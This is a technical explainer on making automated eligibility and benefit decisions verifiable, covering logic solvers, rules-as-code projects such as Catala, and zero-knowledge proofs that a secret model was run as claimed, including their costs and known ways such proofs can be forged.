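| GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

Using a solver does not guarantee accuracy. Another solver-based system, adapted from earlier work, scored 0.700, 0.700 and 0.470 in the second test, below the best text-only matcher each time. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might do better without a solver.

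The answers treated as correct are uncertain. For the first test, they came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges. A clinician reviewed 32 pairs, chosen to include many on which the systems had disagreed, and disagreed with the panel on 15. After reading the panel's reasons, the clinician called ten of the 15 ambiguous, changed their answer on four and kept it on one. The second test used human judgements, but people had made them to rate search results, not to decide strict eligibility. All the patient records were synthetic.

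A clinician also compared VERDICT's written reasons with those of two text-only matchers, 16 cases for each, without knowing which system had written which. VERDICT won 13 comparisons and tied three against the first matcher, and won 11, tied two and lost three against the second. This is weak evidence because the reviewers were coauthors of the paper. In four of the sampled cases, the first matcher was right and VERDICT was wrong, according to the panel. The clinician preferred VERDICT's reasons in three of these and called the fourth a tie, so a reader can apparently prefer well-organised reasons even when they support the wrong decision.

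The clearest advantage is consistency, because a solver that receives the same values always reaches the same decision. The developers wrote a policy for missing information and measured how often the text-only matchers reached the decision it required. The matchers did so in 63–70% of cases without help, and including the policy in their instructions made little difference. Even when they were given the results of VERDICT's component applying the policy to each missing item, their decisions matched the policy in only 71–81% of cases.

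### Removing the stated obstacles

If a refusal names the conditions it actually depends on, removing those conditions should reverse it. VERDICT tests this by having a language model edit the patient's record so that the stated obstacles no longer apply. Another language model checks that the edited record is realistic and contains no new obstacle. The system that issued the refusal then decides again using the edited record.

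Each text-only matcher reversed between 26.6% and 65.0% of its refusals. When a matcher did not reverse a refusal, either the stated obstacle was not the real reason or the matcher failed to mention a second obstacle. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, but a patient who relied on the stated reasons would be refused again either way. Asking for a full list of the necessary changes helped only a little, raising one matcher's rate from 48.9% to 57.7%.

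Once the criteria and the record are in logical form, VERDICT should pass every time, because the solver computes the pivotal conditions from the same statements as the decision. But a language model had to translate each edited record again, so VERDICT reversed only 84.3% of its refusals. That figure is uncertain because the clinician found only seven of 15 sampled edits to VERDICT's cases valid. After a correction for such errors, VERDICT's rate is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%. Its lead over the best text-only matcher, which has a corrected rate of 73%, could be due to chance, but its lead over the weakest, at 24%, is too large to be due to chance.

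The test covers only refusals. A complete version would also change whatever each approval depends on and check whether the system then refuses the patient.

Pivotal conditions also have a drawback, since a dishonest employee can use them to see exactly which entry to alter to get a different result. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* recommends logging and reviewing cases in which somebody later changes such an entry.

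### What the solver cannot check

With GPT-5-mini as its language model, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers on 59 of the 363 pairs in the second test. Its developers traced each disagreement to a cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence, resolved differently from the reference | 31 |
| Reference answers that measured relevance, not strict eligibility | 14 |
| Errors in translating text into logic | 10 |
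| Criteria that a patient's record cannot settle | 3 |
| A trial description with a section missing | 1 |

In one of the ten translation errors, the language model turned an "or" into an "and". Suppose it did this with the family allowance, so that requirement 3 became "*C* ≥ 1 and *D*". An applicant with a child, no disability and an income of €1,450 would be refused. The derivation would contain no mistake, and the letter would correctly state that the formal rule requires a disability. The solver's guarantee covers only the formal representation, which in this case differs from the law.

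The developers also had a language model audit 348 translated criteria from 40 trials, and it counted 328 as fully correct. The other 20 mostly grouped or linked conditions wrongly, mishandled a "not" or left something out. This averages one faulty criterion for every two trials, though many such faults affect few patients. In at least four trials, the translation also dropped half of a range, such as by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The audit counted these errors separately, so the figure of 328 somewhat overstates the translations' accuracy.

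A reader can find such errors because each formal condition links to its source text. But a derivation that looks like a mathematical proof may discourage people from following the link. VERDICT's developers warn that reviewers may examine the extracted evidence less carefully than they would if the reasons were in plain prose, and advise displaying the evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

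Missing evidence caused three times as many disagreements as translation did, and better translation would not remove them. Someone has to decide who bears the consequences of a gap in the file. A strict policy hurts people with thin records, and some groups are more likely to have them. In medicine, how much a record contains depends on factors such as insurance, language and whether the patient sees the same doctor regularly. In the city's case, people who move often or have no lease in their own name may struggle to prove 12 months' residence.

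### Tax and benefit law as code

VERDICT translates a new set of criteria for each trial, but a tax authority or benefits agency applies the same law to millions of people, so it can have experts write the formal version once and examine it closely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces this approach to TAXMAN, a 1977 program that reasoned about tax law.

France's tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the tax authority translates it into a program written in M, a language it designed for this in 1990. The authority long kept the program secret. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how researchers working with the authority built a new compiler, which turned the old code into a public program that others can run on ordinary systems.

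A program that runs may still be hard to compare with the law. Statutes state a general rule, then add exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions, often in distant articles. If a programmer writes these rules as a decision tree, the tree grows explosively with each layer of exceptions. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language that follows the structure of the statute instead. The programmer copies in an article and writes the matching code beside it, expressing the law's exceptions as exceptions in the code, so a lawyer and a programmer can review the two together. The developers also proved the central steps of Catala's compiler correct.

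The developers tried the language on the 27 articles and several executive orders that govern French family benefits. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. When the program's answers differed from those of OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits, the developers found that OpenFisca had left out an article that exempts one-child families in the overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca could have given such a family a wrong answer with no sign that a rule was missing.

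French housing benefit proved hard to derive from the written rules. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes a program written from the law, without access to Cristal, the program that calculates the benefit, and draws on interviews with the ministry staff who draft the rules. It identifies three kinds of choices that programmers make without anyone noticing, which it calls imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. It also reports that nobody had an overview of this whole area of law and that errors in the published texts were normal. A literal translation of those texts into code would reproduce the errors.

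Solvers can help test such code. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program on one invented household and records which conditions that household meets. It then uses a solver to find a household that would take a different path, and repeats this until it has covered as many paths as it can. The largest program it handled calculates the housing benefit, limited to tenants in mainland France with fewer than ten children. Lawyers can review the resulting cases one by one, but they still have to know the right answer to each.

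Translating written rules into code is much easier when the correct answers are already known. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn US tax forms into programs. The best model working alone was 66% accurate. Their system compared each cell of a form with returns from a human-written tax program and repaired the cells that differed. It then got all 51 unseen returns completely right.

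A translation of a law into code can match another program and still misread the law if both contain the same misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that researchers have compared encoded rules with the administration's own code, with calculators or with one another, but not with independent records of what happened to real people under successive versions of a law. Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's designers, points out in *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* (Observatoire de l'IA Panthéon-Sorbonne) that such programs' decisions are interpretations of legal provisions. A court can reject an interpretation even if every program shares it.

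Authority over the code matters as much as its quality. In 2014, the French government's digital incubator launched Mes Aides, an online simulator that showed citizens which social benefits they might claim. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that the government merged it into a larger platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. Catala has reached the proof-of-concept stage in two projects, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

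Other countries have similar projects. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, and in 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as those for taxes and benefits.

### Testing a refusal letter against the law

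Formal rules can be useful even when an agency doesn't derive its decisions from them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses them to check the explanations that agencies send to applicants for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translated the programme's regulations into logic, keeping a citation for each rule, and then translated the explanation in each case. An SMT solver tests whether the law, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, the explanation fails to justify the decision, although the decision may still be correct on other grounds.

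The test used 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions. To create faulty examples, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla kept each explanation and reversed the outcome, so a claim might be approved because the person's income was too high. The solver distinguished sound cases from faulty ones without error in four of five areas of law, and was 90% accurate in the fifth, student status. It was worse at identifying the provision at fault, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. This may be partly because a contradiction can have several minimal cores, each with different provisions.

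Any careful reader would notice that a letter cannot approve a claim because the income is too high, so these results are little evidence of how well the check finds subtler faults. The basic check can also pass a refusal that the law does not support. Suppose the only rule in the formal law is that an income above €1,500 makes an applicant ineligible, and a letter refuses Tomás because he owns a bicycle. No rule contradicts this, so the solver would find the statements consistent. To show that a refusal follows from the law, a checker has to combine the law and the facts with an approval and derive a contradiction. The reversed cases nearly do this, but they also include the letter's own reasoning as a rule, and a rule that bicycle owners are ineligible could produce the contradiction without using the law.

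One of the cases also shows how easily a formal rule loses detail. San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was above the limit for a household of one. The formal rule has one limit for each household size, $2,082 in this example. But the appeal decision gives two limits for a single person, $1,354 in ordinary cases and $2,082 for people in a special category, and lists exceptions for households with an elderly or disabled member. This man's income was above both limits. Whether someone with a monthly income of $1,700 was over the limit would depend on the category, which the formal rule omits.

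### Words like "reasonable"

The figure for the man's income depends on a judgement about which income to count. The county multiplied his wage of $12 an hour by the 14 hours a week it expected him to work, which came to $728.11 a month, and added unemployment benefit of $1,950.30. Under California's rules, a county counts only income that the recipient "reasonably anticipates", meaning income that is reasonably certain to arrive. At the hearing, the man said that his unemployment benefit might be about to end. If the county had considered the benefit too uncertain to count, his income would have been $728.11, far below both limits, and the same formal rule would have let him keep his food assistance.

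Legislators can replace such a term with an exact test. For example, they could count any payment that the applicant received in each of the past two months. Anyone could check this, but the test would also count a benefit that is certain to stop next week. The exact test makes the law easier to compute but also changes it, and only a legislature has the authority to do that. A programmer who quietly writes "two months" into the code makes the same change without that authority, as the French researchers observed.

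The alternative is to have an official judge whether the unemployment benefit is reasonably certain, and to give the solver that finding as an input. Under the formal rule, the benefit counts if the official has found it reasonably certain. The solver's derivation then shows that the refusal follows if the finding is right. *Catala* similarly distinguishes law that is open to interpretation from law that describes a computation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also limit their claims to the parts of legal reasoning that they can formalise, and leave discretion and open-ended standards to people.

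A language model could make the finding faster than an official, and perhaps more uniformly, but *F* would then rest on the model's account of its reasons, which the solver cannot test. Encoding more law would not necessarily help. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues base their system on statutes and regulations and leave out case law because it generally has no single authoritative wording. Yet courts establish what "reasonable" means largely through decided cases.

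Recording *F* separately helps the applicant. The solver would identify it as the pivotal condition, so the man could learn from the letter that he would have kept his food assistance if the county had not counted his unemployment benefit. He would then know what to argue about at the hearing, but he would also need the official's reasons for the finding, and a record containing only "reasonably certain: yes" doesn't include them.

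## Proving that a secret model was run as claimed

A solver can derive a decision only from written rules. Many operators instead use a learned model, a program fitted to past cases by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. Suppose Ana's city switches to such a model and keeps the weights secret so that applicants can't tailor their answers to it. Ana then has no rules or derivation to check. The city can still prove that the model it committed to, applied to her file, returned a refusal. The commitment scheme described earlier relies on this kind of proof.

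*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how such an operator would otherwise have to either disclose far more than the fact it wants to prove or keep its secret and prove nothing. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, let the operator prove the fact without revealing the secret.

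### How a proof can reveal nothing else

Suppose the city has found a way to divide its appeal officers into three panels, with no two relatives on the same one, but doesn't want anyone to know who sits with whom. It numbers the panels 1, 2 and 3 in a random order and publishes a separate commitment to each officer's panel number. A verifier then picks any pair of relatives, and the city opens their two commitments. If the numbers are the same, the city has failed. If they differ, the city renumbers the panels at random, publishes new commitments and lets the verifier pick again.

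If no valid division exists, at least one pair of relatives shares a panel in every round. With 50 pairs, a verifier who picks at random has at least a 2% chance of finding such a pair each time. The city's chance of passing 500 rounds is then below 1 in 20,000, and after about 4,400 rounds it is below 2⁻¹²⁸. The verifier learns nothing about the division, because in each round she sees only two different numbers in a random order, which she could have written down herself.

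A proof about a model works on the same principle, with equations in place of the pairs of relatives.

### Turning the model into equations

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the claim as *f*(*x*) − *y* = 0, where *f* is the model with its secret weights, *x* is the input and *y* is the output. The operator proves this in five steps.

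1. It rewrites the model so that it uses only whole numbers.
2. It expresses the calculation as a list of equations, called constraints, which anyone may read. The weights appear in them only as unknowns.
3. It publishes a commitment to the weights. A separate program turns the constraints into two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
4. For each decision, it runs the model, keeps all the intermediate results and uses them to compute a proof.
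5. The verifier's checker reads the checking key, the input, the output and the proof, then accepts or rejects. If the input is private, the checker reads a commitment to it instead.

Some proof systems generate their keys from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the operator should not generate the keys alone.

The first step is necessary because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, and ordinary AI software rounds its results after every operation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the output then depends on details such as how many cases the machine handles at once and the order in which it adds numbers.

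Suppose the model multiplies Ana's income of €1,520 by a weight of 0.374. The whole-number version might store the weight as 37 hundredths. The product is 37 · 1,520 = 56,240 hundredths, which the model rounds down to 562. Equations can express multiplication and addition directly, but not rounding. The operator therefore supplies the rounded result *q* and the remainder *r*, and the constraints are

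56,240 = 100 · *q* + *r*, and 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 99.

Only *q* = 562 and *r* = 40 satisfy both constraints. To check the second, the proof shows that *r* appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 99. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for square roots and division. It also uses a table, prepared in advance, of all the exponentials the model could need, so that proving each one takes a single lookup.

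The rounding changes the model. With the original weight, Ana's product would have been 568, so a borderline applicant could pass under one version and fail under the other. Real systems keep more digits, but rounding still changes some results. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, and compared the two versions on a standard set of texts. The most likely next token, a word or part of a word, was the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so overall quality can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. The city must therefore use the rounded version to decide actual cases. If it refused Ana with the original and the rounded version would have approved her, the claim that the rounded version refused her would be false, and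 the city couldn't prove it.

### Checking a product without computing it

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Checking such a product takes much less work than computing it, thanks to a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

Let *A* be a tiny matrix of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Let *B* hold the data of two applicants, one in each column, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The operator says that the product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of recomputing *C*, the verifier picks a random number *t*, say 10, and merges the two columns of *B* by adding 10 times the second to the first. This gives

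5 + 10 · 6 = 65 and 7 + 10 · 8 = 87.

Multiplying *A* by this single column gives

1 · 65 + 2 · 87 = 239 and 3 · 65 + 4 · 87 = 543.

If *C* is right, merging its columns in the same way must give the same numbers, and it does: 19 + 10 · 22 = 239 and 43 + 10 · 50 = 543. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, the second sum would have been 553.

For a matrix this small, the check saves no work. But multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million, because the verifier only multiplies matrices by single columns.

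An operator that knows *t* in advance can cheat by changing 43 to 53 and 50 to 49, since 53 + 10 · 49 is also 543. These two errors cancel only when *t* is 10, so the cheating will almost certainly fail if the verifier picks *t* at random from a huge range after the operator has fixed *C*. With larger matrices, errors can cancel for more values of *t*, up to 4,095 in the example above. Solberg therefore draws such numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

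### Checking without seeing the weights

The verifier needs the weights for this check, but the city wants to keep them secret. Proof systems such as zkGPT and Sable avoid this problem by using the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single number.

Take two secret weights, 3 and 5, and two known inputs, 2 and 4. The operator claims that 3 · 2 + 5 · 4 = 26. Both sides treat each pair of numbers as points on a straight line. The weights lie on *w*(*t*) = 3 + 2*t*, which equals 3 at *t* = 0 and 5 at *t* = 1, and the inputs lie on *x*(*t*) = 2 + 2*t*. The operator sends the product of the two lines,

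*g*(*t*) = 6 + 10*t* + 4*t*².

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. To test whether *g* is the product of the two lines, she picks a random *t*, say 7, where *g*(7) = 272. She works out *x*(7) = 16 herself, and the operator uses its commitment to prove that *w*(7) = 17. Since 17 · 16 = 272, she accepts.

If the operator had claimed a sum of 30, it would have had to send a different formula, such as 8 + 10*t* + 4*t*². At *t* = 7 this gives 274, and the verifier would reject it. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of *t*, so a false sum has almost no chance of passing the check.

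Each round of this procedure halves the list, so a billion weights take about 30 rounds. In a model with many layers, each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the claim about *x*(7) becomes a claim about the previous layer. The proof continues backwards in this way until it reaches Ana's data, which the verifier can check.

The method so far saves the verifier most of the work, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. In the tiny example, she could recover both weights by dividing *g* by *x*. Each proof for a large model reveals much less, but Solberg estimates that a proof system of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. A zero-knowledge version mixes the operator's messages with random numbers that the operator committed to beforehand. The messages then look random, but the verifier can still check the sums.

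### Doing without a live verifier

Somebody has to pick *t* at the right moment in these checks, but Ana can't sit at a computer answering the city's messages, and a judge may want to check the proof years later. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the operator compute *t* itself, by hashing everything it has committed to and sent so far. It can't choose *C* to suit *t*, because any change to *C* changes the hash and therefore *t*. It could try one false *C* after another in the hope of a lucky *t*, but each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that this would take impossibly long. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

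### What a proof costs

Proving a computation typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as doing it, because every elementary step needs computationally intensive cryptography, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The latest systems reduce this overhead considerably.

Researchers have often tested proof systems on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In a comparison by Qu and colleagues, ZKML, a system published in 2024, took 4,026 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2. Their own system, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds on the same number of processor threads. Its proof was 101 kilobytes and took 0.35 seconds to check.

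Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, object that zkGPT is a partial implementation that covers only one token. DeepProve covers every token of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent Google model, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At these rates, proving a 1,000-token decision (roughly 750 words) would take just under six minutes with GPT-2 and almost twelve with Gemma 3. Spreading the work over many machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, which would cut the time to about half a minute.

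Proving takes more time per token when the output is short. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to prove runs of only 16 tokens on 32 processor threads. This took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the second largest, which has about six times as many weights. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only 1.8, which means that much of the time doesn't depend on length.

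GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and its smallest version, with 124 million weights, could not write a usable decision letter. In November 2026, two systems managed to prove runs of models that an agency might plausibly use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Solberg's own system, Sable, handles models with around 30 billion weights.

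| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 5 min 45 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 11 min 38 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 23 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 9 s |

The comparison is rough because the last column assumes that the time grows in proportion to the length, and the systems ran on different hardware. FlashProve reaches its rate by proving 24 texts together, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally. Sable's is 41 to 50 times, or about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check. They are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg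 intends them for auditors of open models, so Ana's city could not use Sable to protect its weights.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the one token that follows the text. That may be enough if the model reads Ana's file and answers "grant" or "refuse". For a full letter, the city would need a setting that checks every token against a looser standard.

A third system's speed is harder to assess. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, but as of 12 August 2026 the company had not named its proof system and outsiders could not repeat the test.

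These results don't yet extend to the strongest commercial models. Their developers don't publish how large they are, so outsiders can't calculate how long a proof would take. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which lengthens the text a proof must cover. Sable takes 398 seconds for a text of 16,384 tokens, over four times as long as for 4,096, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

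Many decisions don't need a language model. A credit scorecard with a dozen factors takes a dozen multiplications, compared with billions per token for a large model, so a lender that uses a scorecard has little basis for claiming that proofs take too much computation. An operator can also commit to the model, the data and the result when it makes each decision, then produce proofs later for only the decisions that someone contests or an auditor picks at random. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and then demand proofs of its answers, with penalties for a provider that can't supply them.

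### Cheaper checks and what they ask people to trust

Anchuri and colleagues check only a few steps of the calculation, whereas a zero-knowledge proof covers every step. The operator commits to the value of every neuron, the model's basic unit of calculation, during one run. The verifier picks an output at random, and the operator reveals the committed values of that output and of everything that feeds into it. The verifier recomputes the output from these values and the correct weights. She then picks one of the values at random and repeats the check for it, continuing until she reaches the input. Checking scattered neurons worked less well, because the differences between two models tended to show only in the late layers.

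This cuts the operator's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama 2, the check caught every attempt to pass off a model that behaved very differently. It also withstood several natural ways of forging the intermediate values, but Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that no better forgery exists. A small change is much harder to catch. If the operator alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and calculates everything after it correctly, a random path passes through that neuron only about once in 4,096 tries. The method therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether a company generally uses the model it advertises. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing a substitute, 50 checks have a 99.5% chance, but Ana has only one decision to check. The method in its basic form also shows the verifier some of the weights, so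 it doesn't keep the model secret.

Trusted hardware avoids most of the extra computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program when it starts, then signs the hash with the manufacturer's built-in key. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved program can confirm that this program ran, provided that the hash also covers the weights. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines this approach with occasional zero-knowledge proofs as a second safeguard. In simulations, the design reached 99% of normal throughput for an extra $0.07 per query. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips. NVIDIA does not claim that its H100 chip protects against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious limitation when the distrusted operator has the chip in its own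 building.

An auditor can also run the model again. This takes only one extra run, but the auditor needs the weights and Ana's data, and Ana has to take the auditor's word for the result. The auditor must also check the model against the operator's commitment. Otherwise the operator could use a biased model on the public and hand over a fair one for the audit, a trick that researchers call fairwashing. The auditor's result also has to match the original exactly, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee. Solberg describes one system, TOPLOC, that compares intermediate values approximately instead.

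The auditor could be another computer whose operator is paid to check. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the same machines both answer queries and verify other machines' answers, and operators can't tell which task a machine is doing. The paper proves that under its payment rules, an operator can't gain by making one machine cheat if the others are run honestly. This protects against operators who want money, but an official who wants to harm a particular applicant may accept the loss.

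If two rival servers run the model and get different results, a referee can settle the dispute with very little computation. Suppose the calculation has a million steps. The referee asks both servers for a commitment to their results after step 500,000. If the commitments match, the servers first diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Halving the range 20 times leaves a single step, which the referee computes. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind for AI models. It works only if at least one server is honest. To use it, a city would have to let an independent organisation run its secret model.

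| Method | Extra work | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | about 40 to 100 times the original run in the latest systems | the cryptography, the constraints and the checker |
| Opening random parts | milliseconds | that nobody can forge values that survive the checks |
| Trusted hardware | very little | the chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical security |
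| Re-run by an auditor | one more run | the auditor |
| Two rival servers | one more run, plus any disputes | that at least one server is honest |

### How a false proof can pass

A proof system guarantees only that the constraints hold. If the programmer forgot one, an operator can prove something false. In the rounding example, suppose the programmer left out the rule that the remainder must be between 0 and 99. Then *q* = 300 and *r* = 26,240 also satisfy the equation, since 100 · 300 + 26,240 = 56,240. The city could use 300 instead of 562 and prove a refusal that the model never produced. Ordinary testing would not reveal the omission, because proofs of correct results still pass, so a tester has to try to prove false results.

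Another gap comes from the arithmetic. To save time, proof systems count like a clock and wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed prime number *p*. On a clock with 101 hours, 3 · 34 = 102 shows as 1, so an operator could pass off 1 as the true product. Sable's *p* is about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a large language model come close to that. Solberg therefore attaches limits to every constraint and proves that no calculation within these limits can wrap around. Sable's longest run also makes about 700 billion lookups, and a false value that the operator looked up exactly *p* times would count as zero, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than *p*.

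The Fiat–Shamir method is insecure if a programmer leaves *C* out of the data that the operator hashes, because the operator then learns *t* before it has to fix *C* and can choose errors that cancel, like 53 and 49 in the matrix example. Even a correct implementation relies on the assumption that a hash behaves like a random number. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this assumption can fail for a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol for layered calculations that zkGPT also uses. Earlier examples involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

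Their attack works because the program being proved can also compute hashes. They constructed a program that computes in advance the checks it will face and arranges its calculations to pass them. They also showed how to hide this kind of code in any other program without changing that program's results. The altered program would still decide every case correctly, but its owner could produce valid proofs of false decisions. An operator that writes its own decision program could do this.

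Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that Polyhedra, a company that sold a version of the system, quickly issued a fix. One remedy is to require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't contain the hash function, but not every application can meet this condition. Experts disagree about how serious the attack is. In the short term, Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worries more about ordinary programming mistakes, because real applications are unlikely to use a program with such a part. Ran Canetti of Boston University thinks the attack is probably quite serious, since programmers often modify code and complex code is hard to audit.

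*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the constraints. Fenzi proves that computing the first random number from the finished constraints instead of from the program removes this vulnerability.

Proofs about the proof system can rule out some of these errors. FlashProve includes Lean proofs that its protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights. The programs that implement the protocol were only tested, so a bug in them could still let a false proof through.

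### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that the model was run as claimed. A model that refused people based on the digits of their phone numbers would pass the same check. Ana still doesn't know whether the model is any good, whether her file is accurate or whether the city can legally let a secret model make such a decision.

Language models add a difficulty because their input includes the operator's instructions as well as the applicant's file. If the operator could add "treat applicants from these postcodes as doubtful" for one person and not for another, it could prove that it ran the right model and still discriminate. It therefore has to commit in advance to both the instructions and the weights, and prove that it used them.

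These models also usually choose their words partly at random. An official who wants a refusal could run the model 20 times and keep the least favourable answer. Sable prevents this by computing the random choices from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. FlashProve does not check random choices. It would also accept an answer that the operator had cut short, so a letter could arrive without its final exception in Ana's favour.

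### Accuracy and fairness of a hidden model

An operator can also prove facts about the model's quality, which Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing. The operator proves that its committed model achieves a stated accuracy on a stated set of test cases, while keeping the weights secret. It can use the same methods to prove that it computed an explanation correctly.

The accuracy established by such a proof depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose a lender's hidden model is right about 98% of salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed. On 900 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants, it gets 952 right, an accuracy of 95.2%. On 500 of each, it gets 840 right, or 84%. Both proofs would be valid, but a self-employed applicant would learn little from either because they don't separate the two groups. If the lender may choose the test cases, it will choose the first set.

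Proofs of fairness have the same weakness. The city might prove that its model approves equal shares of men and women in a set of 1,000 files. But if the city chose the files, it could pick strong claims from one sex and weak claims from the other until the shares came out equal. An auditor could instead draw the files at random from the cases the city has already decided, each of which has its own commitment. The city would then have to prove its approval rates for real applicants, which is possible only if the files record their sex. Someone also has to choose the measure of fairness, because equal approval rates can hide unequal error rates, for example if the model turns away qualified women and approves unqualified ones.

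If the operator sees the test cases before it commits to the model, it can train the model to do well on them, so the auditor should keep the test cases secret until the commitment is public. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running the tests inside trusted hardware, so that the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights.

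An operator could also prove how it trained the model, for instance that it used only the data it declared. Qu and colleagues describe this as far harder than proving a single run. Even with such a proof, the declared data may record decades of unfair decisions.

Some facts about a model's accuracy cannot be proved. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. It can prove that its model was right about 95% of its past borrowers, but that test leaves out the applicants it wrongly turned away.

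## Explaining a learned model's decision by its input features

A proof that a lender ran its committed model doesn't show an applicant which facts in her file led to the refusal. If the decision follows a written rule, a solver can identify those facts. A learned model has only weights, so the lender has to explain the refusal afterwards by studying how the model's output depends on its input features, the separate facts in the file.

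There are three main kinds of explanation. A local approximation is a simple formula that imitates the model for files similar to the applicant's. A counterfactual is a changed version of her file that the model would approve. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts in her file that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from the set.

Suppose a lender's model has learned to test an applicant's income, postcode and time in their current job, and to refuse anyone who fails at least two of the three tests. Nobody wrote this rule down, and applicants don't know it. An applicant named Leila fails all three.

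### Local approximations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that works with any model. LIME makes many altered copies of a file, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the outputs. For a model *f* and a file *x*, it chooses the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

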